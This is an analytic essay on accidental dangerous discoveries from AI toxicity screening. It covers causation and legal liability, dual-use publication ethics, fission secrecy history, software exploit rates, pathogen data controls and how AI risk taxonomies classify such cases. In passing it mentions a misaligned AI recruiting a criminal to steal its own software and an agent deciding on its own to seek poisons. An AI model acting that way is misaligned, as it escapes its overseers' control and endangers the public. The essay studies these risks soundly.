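Hart and Honoré illustrate the principle with a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a breeze spreads the fire to a forest, we say he burned the forest down. If the flames are about to go out and a stranger pours petrol on them, we say the stranger did it, even though the cigarette was just as necessary. In their view, we trace a harm back through a breeze but usually stop when we reach a deliberate human act.

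The first premise may not hold, because a group that wants to poison people can choose from many known poisons. If it would have used another one anyway, the attack did not depend on the company's entry. Publication would matter most if the compound were much easier to make or much more lethal than the alternatives.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the sixth premise. Hart and Honoré support it with examples of how judges and ordinary people talk about causes. These examples are good evidence about the word "cause", but they don't show that we should stop looking for earlier causes when we want to prevent harm. Joel Feinberg objected in *Doing and Deserving* (1970) that people often cause the voluntary acts of others. He thought the more we can expect an act, the less it breaks the causal connection, even if the person chose it freely.

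Feinberg's point matters more when a finding has many readers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50,000 people download the company's data and that each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to use it as a weapon. Each is free not to try, and the company couldn't say who might, but the chance that at least one will is about 39%. It would be strange to treat that person's choice as a complete surprise.

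### The unlocked door

Courts face the same problem whenever one person's carelessness gives another an opportunity to do wrong. Their general rule resembles Hart and Honoré's, and the House of Lords applied it to information in the English case *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920). A client had given his accountant a letter that libelled two men. The accountant's partner carelessly left it in a company's office, where the manager read it and told the two men what it said. They sued the client and won. The client then sued the accountant, but the Lords allowed him only nominal damages. Lord Sumner reasoned that even a person at fault is not responsible for an injury that a stranger deliberately inflicts on someone else.

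The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US law, makes an important exception. If the likelihood that someone else will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make conduct negligent, then that act does not excuse the negligent person, even if it is a crime. An earlier case, *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), fits this rule. A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator still had to pay, because the reason to lock the door was to keep thieves out.

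Whether the exception applies to the insecticide company depends on whether publication was careless and, if so, why. A court would ask whether a reasonable chemist would have withheld the entry because someone might make a weapon from it. If the only fault was that the file contained a customer's personal details, the company would not be liable for the poisoning on that ground. If a toxicologist had warned the team that the entry described an easily made weapon, the attack would be the harm the team should have guarded against.

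Even so, the victims might lose in court. The decorator had a contract with the householder, while the company had no relationship with the people the group killed. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff stressed that people generally have no duty to prevent strangers from harming others, but he allowed exceptions, and one of his examples fits rather well. A man keeps the fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, as everybody knows, and boys get in and start a fire that burns down the house next door. Lord Goff thought the man might well be liable to the neighbour. A published recipe for a weapon resembles the fireworks more than the unlocked front door, because the thing left accessible is itself dangerous. An entry in a toxicity table, however, may not be obviously dangerous in the way fireworks are.

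Moral responsibility can extend further than legal liability. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid (2007) start from the dilemma of a researcher who intends only good but whose results other people may use to do harm. They hold that scientists have some responsibility for misuse they can foresee, even though they neither want it nor carry it out. Miller later defends a "no means to harm" principle, according to which people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to do intentional harm.

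Taken literally, this duty would rule out too much. A chemistry teacher can foresee that one of her thousands of pupils may someday poison somebody. Miller and Selgelid weigh the expected benefits of research against the danger, and do not think scientists should give up all work that others could abuse. They also doubt that individual scientists should make this judgment alone, but they don't want governments to take it over entirely. The sensible version is probably that scientists should take more care as the possible harm becomes more specific, serious and likely.

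This account conflicts with Hart and Honoré's less than it first seems to, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The group can be wholly guilty of murder and the company still guilty of carelessness, just as the thief and the decorator both did something wrong. If no competent chemist would have worried about the entry, the company bears little blame, however terrible the attack was.

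### Why the last deliberate act stands out

Psychologists have tested Hart and Honoré's claim that people pick out deliberate acts as causes. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, gave people accounts of chains of events leading to an outcome and asked them to judge the causes, some of which were voluntary acts and others physical events. People tended to think that the voluntary acts explained the outcome better. This preference was not fully explained by how much each cause raised the probability of the outcome.

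The same three psychologists continued the work in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (2010). When a chain consisted only of physical events, people tended to choose the most recent one as the cause. When it began with a human act, they tended to choose the act over the more recent physical event. In a second experiment, which looked for a statistical explanation, people's choices followed their beliefs about whether a cause was sufficient for the outcome more closely than their beliefs about how strongly the cause and outcome were correlated. People also tended to see human acts as closer to sufficient, which explained part of their preference for those acts but not all of it.

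Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, varied intention and foreseeability. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events, and generally gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones. They also rated acts higher on both cause and blame when the results were highly foreseeable. So people's sense of what caused a harm seems to depend partly on how blameworthy they think someone was.

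The insecticide group's attack is intentional and comes late in the sequence, so most people would presumably name it as the cause. If the story mentioned a toxicologist's warning, they would probably assign more of the cause to the company, even though the warning didn't change the compound. In the replication example, where no attacker appears, they would likely trace the cause back to the laboratory. The participants in these experiments were judging harm that had already happened, not classifying AI risks. But the results suggest a reason to be careful with the intuition that the insecticide case is "really" misuse, because that intuition may come from a habit of looking for somebody to blame.

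That habit is often useful. McClure and his colleagues discuss the idea that explanations serve social purposes. Blame can change how people behave, but it can't affect a natural cause like the wind. The habit is less useful when the person to blame is also the hardest to influence. A group willing to commit mass murder probably won't respond to disapproval, but a company that publishes chemical data might respond to a polite request.

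Agreeing on who is to blame also doesn't settle where a risk analyst should count the attack. A home insurer would record the theft in the decorator's case as a burglary, because a burglar took the jewellery. It would still have reason to charge more for houses where people often leave the door unlocked, even if the decorator had won his case. Similarly, suppose that a group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack if the company withholds the entry and a 2% chance if it publishes. Withholding the entry would halve the risk, whether or not anyone could fairly blame the company for publishing it. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the group is the cause of an attack in either case, so the analyst can't use the principle to decide what to do with the extra percentage point.

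## Publication as a separate decision

The extra percentage point in that example comes from the company's decision to put the entry online. The company uploaded the data on purpose, so the decision was not an accident. It wasn't misuse either, because the chemists wanted to save their colleagues some work and had no wish to hurt anyone. But by sharing the data set, they also unintentionally gave somebody a weapon.

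It can be hard to say when someone decided to publish. If a company uploads every result automatically, its managers decided to publish the compound when they adopted that policy, perhaps years before the software flagged anything. Dangerous findings can also spread without publication, as tabun did when it reached the German army through a legal duty to report inventions. But most scientific findings spread through publication, and the people who publish them could usually have waited or left something out.

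### What readers can learn

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes six ways in which passing on true information can create a risk.

| Type of hazard | What creates the risk | In the insecticide case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint | The compound's structure and toxicity score |
| Idea | A general idea, even without the details | The thought that rejected insecticides are a good place to look for poisons |
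| Attention | A pointer to something already public | A news story about the entry |
| Template | An example that others copy | Other companies start publishing their rejected compounds |
| Signalling | What a communication reveals about the sender | Toxicologists avoid the subject because they don't want to look like weapons enthusiasts |
| Evocation | A presentation that stirs up harmful states of mind | A lurid description appeals to someone who would have ignored a table |

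Drawing attention to a hazard may be as dangerous as releasing the data. Bostrom points out that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must work out which would serve him best. A table of 100,000 compounds is little use to him until he knows which one to choose, and he could learn that from a note that the company dropped one because it was extremely toxic to people. The same note would help a poison-control centre, so leaving it out has a drawback.

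Removing the entry later could make things worse. Anyone who compared the old file with the new one would find the missing row at once, and Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. He only catalogues these hazards, however, and does not try to establish how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

### Attackers, defenders and rediscovery

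In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) address part of that question by asking whether publishing a piece of research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would guard against misuse.

A publication helps an attacker most when he is able to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A state weapons laboratory could probably find its own poisons, and most amateurs couldn't make the insecticide company's compound, so the entry matters most to a group with a competent chemist and no research programme. AI could change who is in this zone, because a model that coaches beginners would let less skilled people use the entry, and a model that screens compounds would let more people find the compound themselves.

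How much publication helps defenders depends largely on whether anyone can devise a remedy and get it to the people who need it. Software companies can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. There is still no vaccine against HIV. Nuclear engineering is worse still, since a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

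The insecticide compound probably falls in the middle. Hospitals could check whether existing antidotes work against it, and regulators could control its ingredients. But a private warning would let them do both just as well as a public file would. Shevlane and Dafoe mention limited circulation among scientists as an option.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Its framework leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

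Researchers often defend publishing a finding by arguing that somebody else would soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should not affect the decision. If ten companies hold a finding and each reasons this way, all ten will publish, even if they would all have preferred that none did. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. Researchers should still consider whether an attacker could make the discovery himself, because no publication policy would stop him.

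This is a sensible rule for researchers, but anyone estimating the risk still has to consider rediscovery. If another laboratory would have published the compound six months later, the company's upload only brought the danger forward by six months. AI may shorten the interval, because companies that rent the same model and screen similar catalogues will tend to flag the same compounds. Secrecy then delays the danger by less time, although six months might be enough to test an antidote.

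### Ten groups with the same secret

Rediscovery also means several groups may hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a hypothetical case much like the discovery-to-misuse route. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

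Even when everyone who could publish a finding means well, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing it. The more people there are who could publish, the more likely it is that the most optimistic of them is mistaken. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of publishing something it should have kept secret, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance of finding a dangerous compound in a large search grows in the same way.

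In their model, wrongful publication comes from honest errors of judgment. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose publication would do one unit of net harm, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Each group then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one group publishes is about 50% with four groups and about 82% with ten.

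A vote requiring at least six of the ten groups to agree would remove most of the problem. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. But the groups may not know that the others exist, and as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, consulting others about the finding may spread the secret. Groups that can't talk to each other can still require a larger apparent benefit before they publish.

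Independence matters here too, since the chance would fall back to 10% if all ten groups relied on the same adviser. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* identifies another assumption, that no group learns from what the others do. A group that knows nine others have kept quiet could take their silence as evidence that it has misjudged the danger.

The calculation may be too optimistic for accidental discoveries, because it assumes that every group has recognized and weighed the danger. A group that hasn't noticed the danger will publish as usual, so the finding will come out even if nine other groups keep it secret.

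The case for restraint has a historical weakness. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that the past does not clearly support their principle. It seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they find embarrassing. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, quotes this admission against them. The objection is strong where the whole of society resists a new idea, but weaker for one row in a toxicity table, because science loses little if the row stays private and nobody can take it back once it is public.

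### Fission in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, saw that if each split released more neutrons than it used up, someone might build a very powerful bomb. He wanted physicists to keep such results among themselves. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen.

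In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs what followed. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that physicists might have to stop publishing. Within weeks, Joliot's team and the Columbia group had independently found that fission does release neutrons. The French published this in *Nature* in mid-March. The Columbia group sent its own papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16 and then, after Szilard pressed Fermi, asked the journal to hold them. By early April, Niels Bohr, a laboratory in Washington and leading British physicists had agreed to cooperate in holding back publication.

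Joliot refused, and on April 7 his team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The journal published it on April 22. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and released its papers as well.

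The French team published for several reasons. Joliot believed in openness, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared losing funding if rivals published first. A news service had wrongly reported that an American group had already announced the same result, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, instead blames a letter in the *Physical Review*. On either account, Joliot reasoned that the secret was already out, an argument Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside. The unilateralist's curse only partly describes his decision, because that model leaves out career concerns.

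Secrecy worked better in 1940. In February Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which suggested that a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. In late May Szilard got Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted a route to the material later named plutonium.

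Then, on June 15, the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on the first step of Turner's route. They had not seen the connection with fission so, like the tenth group above, they published without noticing any reason not to. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. These helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although the government had not ordered this.

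Weart thinks publishing the withheld carbon number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reasons to doubt that the number would have made that much difference. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. The Americans could make theirs from unusually pure petroleum coke, whereas Germany was short of every kind of coke and needed it for steel.

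The Germans also knew more than the usual story suggests. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted from theory the value that Fermi measured in 1940. Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in 1941, and the German army's review of February 1942 mentioned the impurities but described purer carbon as practically impossible to produce. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon was suitable, but not where to get any. Secrecy had a drawback on the Allied side, since the British also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

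Joliot's publication probably sped up the German and British programmes by at least some months. Withholding the carbon result probably did not prevent a German reactor. Turner's secret may have been the most valuable, and the Berkeley paper revealed part of it.

### Compounds copied from the literature

Szilard feared what governments would do with a published result. In *Legal highs*, David Nichols, a chemist at Purdue University, describes readers who only wanted something to sell. Nichols studied compounds similar to ecstasy to learn how the drug works in the brain. Between 1992 and 1997, his laboratory published three papers on how one of them, MTA, affected rats. He thought MTA might help treat depression.

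Without Nichols's knowledge, other people made MTA and sold it in tablets called "flatliners". By 2002, six deaths had been associated with it. Nichols notes that some of the people who died had taken several drugs or very large doses, so it would be wrong to attribute all six deaths to his papers. Still, he writes that he had published information that "ultimately led to human death".

The papers showed that rats perceived the effects of MTA as similar to those of ecstasy, and Nichols believes the makers chose it for that reason alone. The papers also showed that MTA affects a chemical messenger in the brain in two ways, and a knowledgeable person who read them carefully might have realized that the combination is dangerous. The makers evidently ignored this second finding.

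Their conduct isn't quite misuse of knowledge, because they presumably meant no harm and wanted their customers to come back. The discovery wasn't accidental either, because Nichols was deliberately looking for compounds that resembled ecstasy. But the case shows that clandestine chemists can find a relevant result in specialist journals, understand enough of it to make a product, and start selling it before the author hears about it.

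It is harder to say how many deaths Nichols could have prevented by keeping quiet. Nichols told Laura Sanders of *Science News* that a Belgian maker of "legal highs" openly said he searched the literature for ideas. Later, Nichols and Fantegrossi argued that much of the demand for such drugs is for products that sellers can market before the authorities restrict them. Without MTA, the makers would probably have copied something else, which could have been safer or more dangerous. Nichols did decide not to study or publish one molecule he knew was very toxic. Nobody can tell whether this saved lives, because there is no evidence of what would have happened if he had published it.

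### How often attackers use published software flaws

Software is unusual because companies count both the dangers that people publish and the ones that attackers go on to use. When a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE. According to the security firm VulnCheck (2026), attackers had used only about 1% of the 2025 flaws by the end of that year. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a lower figure, 256 of more than 48,000, or about 0.5%. Both firms can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and flaws published in December had little time to be attacked.

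Attackers exploit few flaws, but they tend to exploit those quickly. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counts 884 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in 2025. For 29% of them, attacks began on or before the day of the CVE entry, up from 23.6% in 2024. Publication may still have contributed to some of these early attacks, because some of the flaws had appeared in public advisories before they got a CVE entry, as Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*.

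In the first half of 2026, attackers began using another 495 flaws, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The share attacked on or before publication day fell to 23.4%, while the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers were using Copy Fail within about a day, much faster than usual. The median excludes the roughly 99% of flaws that attackers appear not to have exploited.

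AI has so far increased the number of known flaws much more than the number of known attacks. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI. VulnCheck found that only 126 of them had led to published CVE entries and that attackers had used one. One in 126 is about the ordinary rate, but one case is too little evidence to show whether attackers are more or less likely to use flaws found by AI. The total is also small partly because very few of the findings were public.

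AI-written attack programs have had a similar effect. VulnCheck counted more than 14,000 attack programs for 2025 flaws, up from the previous year, and attributed part of the increase to AI. Much of the AI-generated code doesn't work, and some of it is fake.

The 1% figure is a poor guide to pathogens and poisons, because the share of dangerous biological findings that anyone uses could be far lower. Attacking software is cheap, and criminals can do it from another country and make money from it. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do need materials and laboratory skill as well as information.

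But even a very low rate could be unacceptable. Users can usually repair a computer or restore its files, whereas nobody can recall a virus that is spreading from person to person. If scientists published 1,000 findings that could each help someone start a pandemic, the software rate would imply about ten attacks. A rate a hundred times lower would still imply a 10% chance of one.

A record with no attacks would not be very reassuring either. Suppose scientists had published 300 such findings and nobody had used any of them in an attack. If each finding had a 1% chance of being used, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks, so the record could not confidently rule out a rate that high. No one keeps a complete list of dangerous biological findings, and experts probably could not agree on 300.

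### A narrow band of pathogen data

*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black, Crook et al., *Science*, February 5, 2026) proposes that governments, research funders and others restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions. The plan has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, with stricter controls at each higher level, and resembles the system that laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes.

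The proposal is mainly about AI models that learn from the data, which makes the publication decision harder because a model may learn something harmful from thousands of entries that are each harmless on their own. Some of the same researchers had tested this idea with Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans. After further training on such viruses, the model became better at predicting sequences from other human viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports the claim that data restrictions can limit a model's abilities, but predicting a variant is much easier than designing a working virus.

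*AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper, says they endorsed data controls in general, at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The five-level framework is an attempt to work out the details. Axios also notes that the framework comes as the Trump administration wants to move fast on AI and is building systems that learn from huge scientific data sets.

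One objection is that access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked early in the outbreak. Vaccine designers started from a viral genome that scientists had put online in January 2020, and even a few weeks' delay while officials checked who could see it might have led to many more deaths. An emergency exemption would help, provided someone could grant it within hours.

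The restrictions may also be too narrow to work. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative favours different levels of access according to risk, but regards it as an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. Broader controls would impede more ordinary research. Controls would also have to cover many countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears among nations, because the country most favourable to release is the most likely to allow it.

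Accidental discoveries pose a further difficulty because somebody has to assign each data set to a level. A data set whose danger nobody has recognized, like the insecticide company's file, would probably go in an open one. The regular reviews might catch the mistake later, but moving the data to a restricted level would draw attention to them, and by then people all over the world could have copies.

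## Where classification schemes put the case

Suppose the group that found the insecticide company's entry has carried out its attack, and somebody has to place the attack in a list of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now gives more than 1,700 risks from 74 sources. Of the 65 documents, 71% cover malicious actors and misuse, and 75% cover the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Most lists therefore have a place for something like the accidental discovery and something like the misuse, but they differ a good deal in how they classify the case as a whole.

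The facts stay the same throughout this section. The chemists used a small specialised model that predicts toxicity, the model worked as intended, and the group never used an AI system. Some schemes cover only catastrophes or harm to a whole society, so we assume the attack was large enough to qualify.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. On the usual view they describe, an accident is an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, and misuse is a person using one unethically. The insecticide case fits neither definition, because the model worked as intended and the group had no model to misuse. Their main objection, though, was that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, although the causes often go back much further and offer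 more chances to intervene.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" proposes adding a structural perspective, which considers how AI changes the situation in which people act and the incentives they face. In this case, AI makes toxic by-products of research more common, and scientists gain credit for sharing data. These facts explain the background, but the attack is still deliberate.

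Shah and colleagues make structural risk one of four areas, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The attack is not misuse by their definition, as explained earlier. They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm when the AI system did not know that it would. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. If the insecticide model had wrongly rated the compound as safe and farmers had died spraying it, that would have been a mistake. In the actual story the rating was correct, and it harmed nobody until other people had published it, found it, and made and released the compound.

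Misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, fits no better. Even under Shah and colleagues' very broad notion of knowing, one could claim at most that the model knew the compound was toxic, which is what the chemists wanted it to report. The agent in the earlier example, which decided by itself to look for the worst poisons, comes closer to misalignment.

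The fourth area, structural risks, is harder to rule out. Shah and colleagues define these as harms from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. In the original story, a single employee could have prevented the attack by deleting a row. If nine other companies had found the same compound and were about to publish it, no single employee could have kept it secret, and the case would start to look structural even though the attack was the same. But an attacker working alone could still have changed his mind, so a strict reading of the definition may exclude even this case, as it would every murder by one person.

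Shah and colleagues don't claim to cover everything, and they expect many real scenarios to mix the four areas. They grouped risks by which precautions work against them, and for a mixed case they recommend combining the precautions for each area involved. This works well for their example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help steal its software. It is less helpful here, because the case lies closest to mistakes and structural risks, which their paper leaves out of scope. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe mistakes unlikely, and they think structural risks mostly need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't supply alone.

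*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible. People are responsible for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and nobody in particular for systemic risks, which emerge from the way AI becomes part of society. The insecticide group is plainly responsible for its attack, but it did not use AI, so the case is not misuse under this scheme either. Unlike the other schemes, this one has no category for accidents. It classes them as a "risk amplifier", along with competitive pressure, corporate indifference and failures to cooperate. Amplifiers make risks in every category more likely or more severe.

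An accidental finding that makes a later attack easier behaves like an amplifier, but Grey and Segerie define accidents as unintentional failures, and the insecticide model did not fail. One of their examples of such a failure happened while OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model. Somebody accidentally reversed a sign in the code that rewarded good output. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. The drug researchers who produced 40,000 toxic molecules made much the same reversal on purpose. If a chemist had made it through a typing error, the list of poisons would have been both an accidental discovery and an accident in Grey and Segerie's sense.

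Another of their examples, chlorofluorocarbons, is closer to the insecticide case, although the harm did not require an attacker. The chemicals worked well in refrigerators, and nobody who introduced them knew they would damage the ozone layer.

### How the MIT repository would code it

Slattery and colleagues wrote rules for fitting risks that other people had described into one scheme. They code each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Separately, they put each risk in one of seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors, and divide those domains into 24 subdomains.

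The scheme has no specific rule for risks with several stages, but two general rules come closest. If a risk fits more than one level of a causal factor, for example because it is both intentional and unintentional, the coder enters "Other". If it fits more than one domain, the coder chooses the most relevant one. The example given is disinformation written by AI, which could go under either misinformation or malicious actors.

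Slattery and colleagues also code each risk as its source presents it and try not to add their own interpretation. The category for the insecticide case therefore depends on who described it.

| How the source describes the case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Likely domain | Share of the database with these three codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group makes a weapon from published toxicity data | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Malicious actors | 18% |
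| A screening system finds an extremely toxic compound that nobody wanted | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | AI system safety | 15% |
| The whole sequence, from the screen to the attack | Other | Other | After deployment | Whichever the coder thinks most relevant | 4% |

The first two rows are the two most common combinations in the database, but a full description of the case puts it among the rarer ones. The "Other" code in the last row also covers vague descriptions, so a person searching the database could not tell from the codes whether a risk had two clear stages or an unclear source. An early draft of the scheme had a separate label, "Both", for risks that could arise intentionally or unintentionally, but the coders later merged it into "Other" to keep the scheme simple.

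The timing isn't certain either. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, not just its developers, are using it. If the chemical company wrote the model itself and only the model's developers had run it, the finding came before deployment and the attack long afterwards, so all three codes would be "Other".

Choosing the domain also takes some judgment. The weapons subdomain (4.2 in the paper, 4.3 on the website) covers using AI systems to develop weapons, and the group used none. The subdomain for AI systems with dangerous capabilities includes mass harm that such capabilities may cause because of malicious people. It might fit the case better, but it belongs to the domain for AI safety and failures. One person coded each risk in this project, with team discussion where needed, so another careful coder might have chosen differently.

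An early draft of the definition of intent counted side effects as unintentional. In the final version, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is unexpected. Anyone who runs the million-candidate search described earlier should expect about ten dangerous compounds, so the final definition, taken literally, makes those findings intentional even though nobody wanted them. That agrees with Krueger's view of accidents but not with Byrnes's. Slattery and colleagues changed the wording because the old definitions were too loose, so they probably did not mean to take sides.

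They acknowledge that the database doesn't separate instrumental risks, such as a badly trained AI system, from terminal ones, such as an AI system causing harm, and doesn't record how risks affect each other. The toxic entry is an instrumental risk.

### What the makers of the AI expected

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, designed a scheme in which every case gets a place. They borrowed the idea from fault trees, which engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. Anyone classifying a harm to society from AI answers up to five questions in order and stops at the first "no":

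1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, that is primarily accountable for creating the AI technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is willful indifference.
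5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is criminal weaponization, and if they were, it is state weaponization.

The insecticide model has an identifiable maker, who did not expect a pest-control tool to change society. The answer to the second question is therefore no, which makes the case "bigger than expected". Critch and Russell give the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as one example of this type. That seems close to this case, except that the group repurposed one line of the prototype's output and never had the prototype itself.

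The result changes if the chemists rent a general-purpose model from a large AI company instead, even if the compound, the data file and the attack are identical. The company probably expects its model to have a major impact on society, so the case moves on to the third question and becomes "worse than expected". If the company has also warned that AI could help people make weapons, it expected a substantial risk, and the case becomes willful indifference. This seems unfair to a company that gave the warning and then worked hard on safeguards, because the tree has no branch for creators who foresee a danger and try to prevent it.

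The attackers' intentions don't affect the classification. Criminal weaponization applies when criminals create an AI system to do harm, and the insecticide group created only the poison. The scheme therefore places a deliberate mass killing among the harms that nobody expected. A police officer would find this very strange, but it is reasonable for a scheme about the accountability of the people who build AI.

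Critch and Russell themselves point out that covering every case doesn't make a scheme useful. One could sort all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, and no case would be left over.

### Lists of catastrophic risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sorts these risks into four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The section on malicious use covers the possibility that AI will speed up the discovery of new chemical and biological weapons, and cites the 40,000 toxic molecules. Organizational risks include accidents and poor safety culture at the organizations that develop and deploy advanced AI. A company that publishes a poison by oversight has much in common with these, although it uses AI rather than developing it.

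They also describe how a risk in one category can increase the risk in another. In one scenario, competition leads a company to spend less on security, its AI system leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. The organizational failure makes malicious use more likely. With a finding in place of the AI system, this scenario is very nearly the insecticide case. Hendrycks and his colleagues do not give such combinations their own category, so the four headings alone would not show them.

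The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. The insecticide attack most obviously belongs there, because the model did not malfunction and the systemic risks concern such things as jobs and human autonomy. But the category fits only loosely, because the report is about general-purpose AI, which neither the group nor the chemists used.

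The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) largely avoids the question of intent. It names four systemic risks, and it defines one of them, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, to include accidents as well as attacks. A provider therefore does not have to decide whether the insecticide case was an accident or an attack before considering it. But this part of the Code applies only to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models and choose to sign it, so it does not cover the small toxicity model. If the chemists had rented one of the large models, its provider would have had some reason to consider findings of this kind, though the Code mainly describes the risk as making weapons easier for malicious people to obtain.

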